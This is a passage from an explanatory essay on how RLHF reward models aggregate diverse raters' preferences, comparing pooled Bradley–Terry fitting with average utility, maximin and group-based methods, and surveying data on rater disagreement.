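Aouad and colleagues analyse raters who do waver. Each rater has a list of weights describing how much they care about each feature of a response, and maximising average utility would mean using the plain average of these lists. If the differences in features between compared responses follow a bell curve, the pooled fit is instead proportional to

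average over raters of [vᵢ × (rater i's weights)],

where vᵢ is the average variance of the rater's choices. For a single pair, this variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the rater picks a given response. It is 0.25 for someone who is completely torn, 0.20 for someone who picks one response 73% of the time, and 0.02 for someone who picks it 98% of the time. Pooling thus discounts raters for being sure of what they want.

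Pooling caps the influence of those who care most, so the paper overstates the result when it says that, in the limit, the fit ignores them. The multiplier vᵢ shrinks towards zero as preferences strengthen, but the weights it multiplies grow, and the product levels off. Take a rater whose utility gaps are typically about one unit. By the paper's formula, someone with the same tastes held four times as strongly has about 1.8 times that rater's influence, and nobody can have more than about 1.9 times. Similarly, the opponents in the 70–30 example still cast almost their full 30% of the votes.

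### Is a consistent choice a strong preference?

So far we have assumed that people choose more consistently when more is at stake for them. A one-unit gap in utility is whatever gap makes a rater pick the better response 73% of the time. This assumption lets researchers calculate utilities from choices, and most of the results in this section depend on it, but consistency is a doubtful measure of how much people care.

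How consistently people choose depends on how easy the comparison is as well as how much is at stake. Someone offered either £1 or £2 will take the £2 every time, although the extra pound hardly matters to them. The same person may waver between two cancer treatments even when one would give them several more years. In the kidney-allocation data that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, people who saw the same question again gave a different answer only 6.9% of the time. When raters are that consistent, they can behave almost the same way whether the stakes are small or large.

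The assumption also implies a comparison between people. A careful rater and a distracted one might have the same amount at stake in a response, but the careful one will choose more consistently and so appear to care more. Harsanyi knew that putting two people's utilities on one scale required a further judgment. Using one noise level for all raters builds that judgment into the model, because it treats everyone's noise as the common unit.

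Even this method won't work on ordinary preference data, which rarely include repeated answers from the same rater to the same question. Response times might be a substitute, if people decide faster when they care more. In tests on simulated choices, *ResponseRank* (2025) used response times and recovered the sizes of utility differences better than Bradley–Terry fitting did without them. Real raters also differ in how fast they read, so response times would need careful adjustment before anyone could use them to compare people.

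### Same votes, different averages

Even if we accept that consistency reveals strength, we can't determine from a pooled dataset which response has the higher average utility. The option wins 51.7% of comparisons in the 70–30 population, and it would win the same share in a population where everybody gains 0.07 units from it. Average utility is −0.5 in the first population and +0.07 in the second, so Harsanyi's observer would reject the option in the first and accept it in the second. Any training method that uses only the anonymous choices must favour the same response in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

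Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters always pick the response they prefer, no method can always rank responses correctly by average utility, even from unlimited comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any model in which the chance of choosing a response varies smoothly with its utility. Halpern and colleagues identify an exception. If that chance rose linearly with the utility gap between two responses, averaging the chances would be as good as averaging the gaps. The logistic function is approximately linear only for small gaps. Developers could also ask raters for numerical scores and average those, but they would have to assume that a 7 means the same thing from every rater.

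Pooling can still rank responses by average utility. Each person's utility for a response is the population's average plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling gives the right order if these deviations are independent from one response to the next and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. These conditions might roughly hold when raters compare summaries that differ only in clarity, where each reader's quirks are as likely to favour one summary as another. They don't hold for the Pell Grant, because most students' deviations are small and a minority's are large and all in one direction.

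Even if most people prefer the response with the higher average utility in every pair, the fitted reward model can still rank a response above one with higher average utility. The same researchers construct a population where this happens. It is possible because Borda scores depend on the whole list of alternatives, as in the colour vote.

### How much utility can pooling lose?

Since no method can guarantee the best average utility, researchers ask how far short each one can fall. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average, while one with a distortion of 2.5 might deliver only 40% of it.

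They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a rater prefers A to B with probability σ(k × (uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B))). The number k measures how decisive raters are. With one comparison from each rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is close to k/2 when k is large. For standard training with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this number. They also show that it can be roughly k or worse when k is large.

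| Decisiveness, k | Chance of picking a response that is better by the full scale | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The limit on all methods comes from a constructed population whose votes don't show which response is best. Let k be 5, and suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from any other. The remaining 80% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from any other. When the special response is compared with another, the minority almost always votes for it and the majority votes against it only 62% of the time, so the votes split 50–50. Votes between any two other responses also split evenly. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but the votes don't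 distinguish it, so a method has little chance of finding it when there are many responses.

Standard training does worse once developers penalise drift from the starting model, as they normally do. Gölz and colleagues give an example with a popular, a decent and a niche response. Nearly everyone loves the popular response, gets a little from the decent one and gets nothing from the niche one. A tiny minority loves only the niche response. If almost all comparisons involve the popular response, the reward model learns mainly how often each of the other two beats it, so it can score the niche response slightly above the decent one. If the starting model also almost never produces the popular response, the drift penalty keeps that response rare, and training mainly shifts probability from the decent response to the niche one.

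When k is 10, two people in 10,000 are enough to cause this. The niche response then has an average utility of 0.0002, compared with about 0.1 for the decent one. In general, the loss can grow exponentially with k, and it has no upper limit if developers don't draw the two responses in each comparison independently. The example is extreme because it requires the popular response to appear in the data more than 20,000 times as often as either of the others. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when the comparisons come from the starting model, which would be more usual.

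Nash learning from human feedback, a method that looks for a policy no other policy would beat in a vote, always has the lowest distortion in the table, with or without the drift penalty, but its guarantee weakens as raters become more decisive. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explain that perfectly consistent choices reveal the order of a person's preferences but not their strength.

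These are worst cases, and the losses measured so far are smaller. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and kept other ratings to measure how satisfied people would be. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. A method that could give different groups different coffees reduced this to 1.08. This is an easy test, though, because few people have much at stake in a choice of coffee.

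Wojtowicz and colleagues examined weightier choices, including who should receive a kidney, which charities should receive donated food and whom a self-driving car should spare. They proved that if there is no limit on how strong preferences can be, letting a randomly drawn rater decide can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. The worst case is again a small group with a very strong preference facing a large majority with a weak one. They did not find that pattern in their data, where the random rater lost only a limited share of welfare. People judging kidney patients mostly agreed about which considerations mattered but differed over how much each one mattered. However, the participants were judging cases that affected others, and the researchers inferred how strong their preferences were from how consistently they chose. The students in the Pell Grant example would be deciding about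 their own lives, where a minority is more likely to have far more at stake than everyone else.

Distortion is a ratio between averages, so it is meaningful only if utilities have a common unit and a true zero. That is a strong assumption, and Harsanyi's utilities have no natural zero. The ratio is meaningless in the 70–30 example, where the average is −0.5 with the option and 0 without it. The bounds are most useful for comparing training methods under the same assumptions, and they don't measure how much welfare is lost with any actual chatbot.

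### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose changing the loss function so that pooled data do recover the average ordering, at least for some populations. Their sign estimator replaces the logistic loss, which depends on how far apart two scores are, with a loss that depends only on which score is higher. Minimising it gives the scores that contradict the fewest judgments. These scores aren't fitted to the size of each majority, so confident and hesitant raters can't pull the gaps between them in different directions. The new loss is hard to minimise exactly, so they use a smooth approximation and sharpen it as training goes on.

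The method requires people's preferences to be symmetric around the average. For everyone who likes a response more than average by some amount, someone else must like it less than average by the same amount. If two responses have equal average utility, these deviations cancel out and the vote splits evenly. If one has a higher average, it gets more than half the votes, so the estimator, which follows the majority on each pair, favours it. Economists often assume this kind of symmetry when they model consumers' tastes. Standard training can get the average wrong even when preferences are symmetric.

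To test the method, they built 200 artificial personas from the survey answers of real Americans and asked a language model how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. They turned these probabilities into utilities for each persona and treated the average as the truth. They measured the angle between the fitted feature weights and the true average weights, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. Standard fitting was off by 63° and the sign estimator by 41°. The share of pairs on which the fitted model disagreed with the true average fell from 12% to 8%. The method assumes that preferences are symmetric, and the personas' preferences were not, so it can help even when that assumption fails.

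The experiment is probably weak evidence about sharp conflicts. One language model played all the personas, and two randomly chosen personas differed by only 10 percentage points on a typical pair. The true utilities also depend on the assumption that a more certain choice expresses a stronger preference.

The sign estimator also has a more basic limitation, which is that it makes the same mistake as standard training in the population Aouad and colleagues use to show what is wrong with standard training, where 70% gain a little and 30% lose a lot. The option wins 51.7% of comparisons, so a method that follows majorities must rank it first. The results for the Pell Grant and the medium-length summary would also stay the same. In all three cases a few people care far more than the rest, and Harsanyi's observer and a majority vote are most likely to disagree in populations like these.

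### Should strong preferences count for more?

A reward model that fails to maximise average utility is at fault only if average utility is the right goal. Shirali and colleagues defend that goal partly on technical grounds. A person's choices reveal at most the differences between their utilities for different options, not the levels of those utilities. Under mild assumptions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine people's utilities that doesn't depend on those levels, and equal weights are the natural default. They add that the choice of goal is a social and political question, that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight, and that some people's preferences may not fit a utility function at all.

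One reason to limit the weight of strong preferences is that some of them are dangerous. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences. Without a ceiling on each person's influence, a small group that badly wants a chatbot to repeat its propaganda could outweigh a large majority that would only mildly dislike this.

Another reason is that people can exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider raters who report how strongly they feel, and whose reports affect the trained model as Bradley–Terry choices would. They prove that a rater always gains by exaggerating further. If raters can only say which response they prefer, and the model answers each question in proportion to the votes on it, nobody gains by lying. This no longer holds when training selects a single winner from many responses, because the Borda rule can reward tactical voting,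 but raters still can't give their own votes extra weight.

These are good reasons for caution about any procedure that asks people how much they care and relies on their answers. They don't justify the particular ceiling that pooling imposes, which follows from the shape of the logistic function and which nobody chose for these purposes. The ceiling limits the weight given to the poorer student's need for information about college funding in the same way as the weight given to the propagandist's zeal. Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences doesn't justify the ceiling either, because he never excluded a preference merely for being strong.

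## Does a pooled reward model protect those it serves worst?

A reward model that fails to maximise average utility could still satisfy maximin, which ranks options only by how the worst-off person fares. The table shows whether pooling satisfies maximin in the two populations where pooling and average utility disagreed, and in a third where 90% of people gain 1 unit of utility from an option and the other 10% lose 1 unit.

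| Population | Pooling picks | Average utility picks | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% gain 1 unit from an option, 30% lose 4 | The option | Going without | Going without |
| Three types of reader, three lengths of summary | Medium | Short or long | Medium |
| 90% gain 1 unit from an option, 10% lose 1 | The option | The option | Going without |

In the first population, pooling conflicts with both maximin and average utility. The option narrowly wins the vote, although it lowers the average and leaves 30% of people 4 units worse off. In the second, pooling gives the same result as maximin. A medium summary gives every reader 1 unit, while a short or long one gives two of the three types nothing. In the third, pooling gives the same result as average utility. If people choose by the Bradley–Terry model, the option wins 68.5% of comparisons and raises the average by 0.8, but it leaves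 the 10% at −1 instead of 0.

The agreement with maximin is fragile because only pooling depends on group size. Suppose the readers waver, and the type that mildly prefers medium summaries shrinks from a third of all readers to 32%, with the other two types still equal to each other in number. Pooling then ranks the medium summary last, while maximin still picks it.

Pooling's agreement with average utility depends on the minority having little at stake. Shirali and colleagues describe another population split 90–10, in which the majority slightly prefers a response that the minority finds offensive. Each majority member gains 0.5 units of utility from it, and each minority member loses 10.5. The response is now worse by both average utility and maximin, but pooling still picks it because it wins 56% of comparisons. Whether pooling agrees with either standard therefore depends on the population,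 which pooled data don't show.

The maximin column also assumes that everyone starts out equally well off. As with Ann and Bob, the maximin choices could change if some people started out better off than others.

### A reward model for each group

If pooling protects the worst-served group only by chance, developers could train for that group directly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this, after proving a theorem about what a minority loses under a single reward model.

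The idea behind the theorem is simple with two groups. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group that picks response A over response B nine times in ten, and 20% belong to a group that picks A one time in ten. A's pooled win probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, which is 16 percentage points from the majority's rate and 64 points from the minority's. Each group's distance from the pooled figure is the gap between the groups, here 80 points, multiplied by the share of raters outside the group.

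Chakraborty and colleagues extend this from choice rates to the reward model's parameters. If a group supplies a share η of the data, the parameters that fit its own choices differ from the pooled ones by at least

ε × (1 − η) / (4D),

where ε measures how far the group's preferences stand apart from everyone else's, and D is an upper limit on the size of the features that describe a response. They then show that a policy trained on the pooled scores must fall short, by the group's own standards, of a policy trained for that group alone. The minimum shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive, and also as developers weaken the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

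This impossibility result is less damaging to pooling than its name suggests. The theorem compares one shared policy with policies tailored to each group. When groups want different things, any shared policy, including one trained by maximin, will fall short of the tailored policy for at least one group. The theorem shows that pooling places most of this shortfall on small groups, which is a reason to consider other ways of distributing it.

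Their method has two stages. The first fits a separate reward model to each group of raters. Datasets rarely record which group a rater belongs to, so the method sorts raters by their choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, and refits each model to the raters assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Developers must choose the number of groups and record which judgments came from the same rater, information that pooling discards.

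The second stage trains a single policy to make the following quantity as large as possible:

lowest average score among the groups − β × (drift from the starting model).

At each step, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score and adjusts the policy to raise that score. A different group's score may then be the lowest.

### How well does it work?

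The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Four fifths of the simulated raters preferred positive reviews and one fifth preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long-winded reviews, while maximin training produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy test because the raters who liked positive reviews hardly cared about length and those who liked short ones didn't care about sentiment, so one review could please everybody.

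The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. Each trial paired two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

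Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 judge their answers against those of the original Tulu2-7B, according to each group's tastes. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won. The first figure in each cell is for the group that formed the majority in the uneven mix.

| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
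| Maximin | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, groups equal | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Compared with the single reward model from the ten-to-one mix, the minority gained 10 to 15 points under maximin and the majority lost nothing. But the paper describes fitting the two separate reward models on an even mix of users, so the middle row is probably the fairer comparison. There the second group gains 2 to 8 points. The first group also gains slightly, which suggests that part of the improvement came from cleaner reward models and not from a change in whose interests came first. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance.

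Real reward models also serve some groups worse than others. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) compared the opinions that reward models favour with those of different demographic groups. The models matched several groups' opinions poorly, and some systematically rewarded harmful stereotypes. Prompting a model to favour a particular group's views did not fully correct the problem.

### When the worst-served group is small

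When each group has its own reward model, smaller groups provide fewer judgments to fit theirs, so the method has the least data on the people who most need its protection. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that maximin training served a minority of film-review raters noticeably worse when they made up less than about 20% of all raters.

Their alternative keeps the maximin objective but changes how the reward models learn. It uses everyone's judgments to learn a shared set of traits that people care about, such as correctness or brevity, and uses each group's judgments only to learn how much weight that group gives each trait. They tested it on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, both groups valued brevity and the minority also wanted a positive tone. For the mathematics problems, both wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred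 them brief and the minority wanted detailed working. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority's share of raters | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
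| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A maximin policy trained on the groups' true scores reached 0.81 on the reviews and 0.42 on the mathematics, so both methods could still improve considerably. Shared traits helped most when the minority was tiny. In the mathematics test, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%. Mukherjee and colleagues also designed the groups to have something in common, the condition under which their method should work best.

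Other researchers have moved away from maximin. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, fit a reward model to each person and offer developers a family of rules for combining them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives each group influence in proportion to its size, which protects a small group from being ignored but doesn't give it priority. Another approach maximises average welfare subject to a minimum for each protected group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says several of these methods make the aggregation rule more explicit, but that some of the theory connecting them to social choice is not yet settled practice.

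### A guarantee for every group

In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues offered a guarantee for every group by letting the policy treat users differently. Their algorithm uses the kind of information many chatbots already have about a user, from account settings or earlier conversations, to place each user in one or more groups. Developers must define these groups in advance. The groups may overlap, so one person can count as over sixty, a parent and a coffee expert.

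The algorithm keeps a recommended mix of responses for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of their groups' mixes. During training, each person makes one comparison, which updates the mixes for all their groups. With enough comparisons, the method guarantees every group the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee for a whole population. Distortion here compares the group's average utility with what it would get from the best single mix for that group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the limit on drift allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. However, the guarantee requires more people as the smallest group's share of the population falls.

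This method outperformed Nash learning in the coffee experiment. Serving the four coffees at random, with no training, also did better than Nash learning for the worst-served group, with a distortion of 1.12 against 1.28. Nash learning raised average satisfaction across the population but lowered it for several groups, so a method can improve the average while leaving some people worse off than they would be without training.

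In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The worst-served group's distortion was 1.07 with the new algorithm, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 when answers were chosen at random. Random choice did badly here partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. Because one language model played all the personas, these ratings are weaker evidence about human disagreement than the coffee ratings are.

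This guarantee differs from maximin because it measures each group against its own best outcome, so a group that would do badly even with its favourite responses gets no priority. Maximin, however, can neglect a group that is just above the bottom. Brodkey and colleagues make a similar point about methods that minimise the largest training loss of any group, since a group with a smaller loss may still be far from its own best outcome. Their approach gives different people different answers, so it can't help when everyone has to receive the same one.

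### Choices don't show who is worst off

Maximin training has to compare groups' scores to find the lowest, but raters' choices reveal only the gaps between each person's own utilities for different options. If we add 5 to all of one person's utilities, that person's choices stay the same.

This is why Shirali and colleagues favour a weighted sum. They prove that only affine rules, meaning weighted sums with a constant added, rank responses in the same order whatever constant we add to each person's numbers. Average utility is an affine rule, but maximin is not. If the added constants mustn't matter, the value of moving from one response to another can depend only on how much each person gains or loses by the move. Moving from A to C is the same as moving from A to B and then from B to C, so the values of those two moves must add up to the value of moving from A to C. Under mild conditions,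 such as continuity, only weighted sums have this property.

The summary example shows how maximin fails. Suppose the readers who love short summaries are 5 units worse off than we assumed, whichever summary they get.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who love long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers who love short summaries | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Readers who mildly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
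| Average utility | −0.33 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| Utility of the worst-off | −1 | −4 | −5 |

All three types would make the same choices as before. Average utility still ranks the short and long summaries equally and the medium one last. But maximin now picks the short summary instead of the medium one, because the readers who love short summaries are worst off whichever summary is chosen. When one group is far enough behind the others, maximin always picks that group's favourite response, but even unlimited comparisons would not show which group that is.

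Maximin methods therefore need the extra assumption that equal scores mean the same level of well-being in every group. A developer could supply it by convention, for example by setting each group's average score for the starting model's responses to zero. Maximin would then maximise the smallest improvement over the starting model. That may be a reasonable aim, but it treats all groups as equally well served by the starting model, even if that model suited one of them far better.

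In simulations, researchers can avoid the problem because they set the groups' true scores themselves. Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, built them from measures of tone, length and correctness on fixed scales. They also state a lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy spreads its probability most evenly over the possible responses. This can't be true in general without a convention for the constant added to each group's scores. Adding 10 to all of a group's scores can mean it is no longer the worst off, but doesn't change its ideal policy.

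The proposition shows that developers can't work out how to pursue maximin from choices alone, not that maximin is the wrong goal. Average utility also requires a common unit, which choices don't supply. Maximin training needs one too, because it averages each group's scores before comparing them. The groupwise guarantee avoids comparing levels between groups, but like any distortion ratio it needs a true zero. Brodkey and colleagues supply one by assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1.

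Arrow raised a similar difficulty in his review of *A Theory of Justice*, where he asked how we can know enough about other people's welfare to apply a principle of justice. Rawls answered by comparing income, rights and other primary goods instead of welfare. Otsuka (2025) notes in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls's later case for the difference principle starts from an equal division of income and wealth. Citizens can check who has more or less than an equal share, but reward scores have no comparable public benchmark.

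### Is maximin over groups of raters Rawlsian?

Training for the worst-served group resembles Rawls's difference principle, but Chakraborty and colleagues don't claim him as their source. They cite Sen's work on the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which society should maximise the minimum utility of its members. Rawls's principle differs from that rule in what it governs and in how it defines the worst off.

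The difference principle governs the basic structure of society. In *The Basic Structure as Subject*, Rawls (1978) wrote that his theory doesn't look for first principles that apply equally to every subject. In a note on Harsanyi's critique, he wrote that maximin "was never proposed as a basis for morality". It was one of several principles, and the others limited how it could apply. He also rejected Harsanyi's reading of him as claiming that the number of people affected determines which principles hold. A single reply from a chatbot is clearly not part of the basic structure. A model that most people depended on for education or work might be, if the basic structure is defined broadly to include any institution that profoundly affects people's lives. Even then, equal liberties and fair opportunity would take priority over the difference principle, and maximin training has no counterpart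 to either.

Rawls identifies the least advantaged by their primary goods, whereas a group's reward score reflects how much its members like the responses. Suppose a group of wealthy gourmets finds fault with every restaurant a chatbot recommends. Maximin over scores would train the chatbot to please them first, though they are not among the least advantaged members of society. The method also groups people who make similar choices, so rich and poor raters who like short reviews would end up in the same group.

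This could change what the college-admissions assistant says. Suppose each well-off student loses 1 unit of utility by reading about the Pell Grant, and each poorer student loses only half a unit by not hearing about it, because a teacher will probably mention it anyway. A maximin method that starts both groups at zero would leave the grant out, because the largest loss is then half a unit instead of 1. A method that ranked the students by income, as Rawls ranks citizens, would keep the grant in.

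Developers could reply that they can borrow maximin without Rawls's theory. Economists were already doing so by 1974, when Rawls defended maximin as a criterion of equity and noted that they were discussing it in connection with income tax. A developer might adopt the rule because it is easy to state and stops a majority from outvoting a small group on every question. Many participants in Weidinger and colleagues' experiments also chose it for an AI assistant when they didn't know their own position.

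This reply is fair, but a developer who borrows the rule gives up Rawls's main defence against Harsanyi. Suppose a change to a chatbot would give 999 people in 1,000 100 units each and take a tenth of a unit from the remaining person, who is no better off than the others. Maximin rejects the change. Rawls could answer that he never meant the difference principle for such cases, but a developer who applies maximin to chatbot responses has chosen to use it there, and needs their own reasons for giving the worst-served group absolute priority. Those reasons are fairly strong when a response affects whether a student can afford college, and much weaker when the groups disagree about how long a film review should be.

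## How much do raters disagree, and about what?

Most of the populations in which pooling differs from average utility or maximin are hypothetical. How much they matter in practice depends on how often real raters disagree, and why.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same answer about the same item. If 60% of raters prefer a warm reply and 40% prefer a blunt one, two raters drawn at random agree 52% of the time, because both choose the warm reply in 36% of draws and the blunt reply in 16%.

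A raw percentage can look high merely because one answer is common. Suppose two raters each flag 10% of chatbot conversations as unsafe. If they flagged conversations at random, they would still agree about 82% of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this and works with any number of raters:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

If the two raters agree on 85% of the conversations, they disagree on 15%. Chance alone would produce 18% disagreement, so alpha is only 1 − 15/18, or about 0.17. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at chance level. Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for chance agreement between two raters, and its weighted version counts large differences on a scale more heavily than small ones.

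You can't tell from a low alpha why raters disagree. They may be tired or guessing, or they may understand the task differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Raters who understand the task the same way may still want different things. Some may be indifferent, since several responses to a prompt can be acceptable, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out. More votes help with guessing and clearer instructions help with misunderstanding, but neither resolves a conflict over what people want.

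### How often raters disagree

OpenAI reported in 2022 that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic reported that year that its researchers agreed with its raters about 63% of the time on its helpful-and-harmless data. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so 73% agreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.46. Agreement of 73% could mean that every pair of responses splits raters 84 to 16, perhaps because of occasional mistakes. It could also mean that raters are unanimous on about 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

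Researchers need several judgments of each item to distinguish these cases, but most datasets lack them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the data Anthropic released has one rater per prompt. Their dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of its prompts.

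Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) went furthest in this direction in *DICES Dataset*. They asked 123 Americans to judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of "unsafe". The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 verdicts on every conversation. Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

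The majority's verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. The expert saw a danger that the majority didn't in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Individual slips largely cancel out among 104 people, so the gap probably reflects different standards of safety. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from noise needs more work. For example, when screening raters, they took identical verdicts on every conversation as a sign of poor work, but a rater might sincerely have found them all acceptable.

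Safety judgments are a special case. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied ordinary requests to chatbots, using the individual votes behind two datasets whose publishers had released only the combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared the two responses in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the responses in 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, counting pairs with only one dissenter. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

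For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models about subjects they chose, many of them controversial. Participants rated up to four responses to each opening prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software converted to a score from 1 to 100. Because participants wrote their own prompts rather than all judging the same responses, the data give no simple agreement rate, but they show that no model suited everyone. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared alongside the others on offer.

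### What the disputes are about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
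| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |

Most of these disputes concern style. If pooling always gives people longer answers than they want, they lose a little time. Disputes over refusals are more serious because they can concern what a chatbot should help with at all. In one MultiPref pair, a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refused and the other complied. The share of disputes over refusals depends on which prompts the developers include. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains part of the difference between the two columns.

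Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not rater error. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses. A careless choice between two responses of different lengths would look like a disagreement about length. The researchers' classifications also agreed only moderately with one another (kappa of about 0.6). The study does show that most of the pairs gave raters something reasonable to disagree about.

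People also disagree about how important it is for a response to reflect their own values. Before talking to any model, PRISM's participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

Conflicts over values may be more common than preference data suggest, because raters can disagree only about the responses they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the language model writes four secular replies, the raters' choices among them will not reveal this difference.

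The same researchers surveyed nationally representative samples from Community Alignment's five countries, 15,000 people in all, to see how people choose when the responses do differ in values. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses each. For most prompts, the researchers had prepared a response at each end of one of two scales of values, a balanced response and a language model's default reply. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country.

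Language models varied far less than the people surveyed. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of those people. A set of four responses sampled in the usual way included a traditional one 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

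The survey shows how people divide when researchers give them deliberately contrasting options, but not how often ordinary questions produce such a contrast. It also shows that a high agreement rate can be misleading. If all the candidate responses share an outlook, raters who reject it may still agree about which response is best written.

### The same rater, asked again

Some disagreement between raters is really inconsistency within each of them. Measuring this requires asking the same rater twice, which developers seldom do.

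Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to see what value could explain those scores. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Some of this variation might come from the task's layout, since participants rated several responses side by side and a greeting could score lower next to a better one.

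The team also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points between the two prompts, and 17% differed by more than 30. Three pairs are too few for a general estimate, but these differences are large for judgments about safety.

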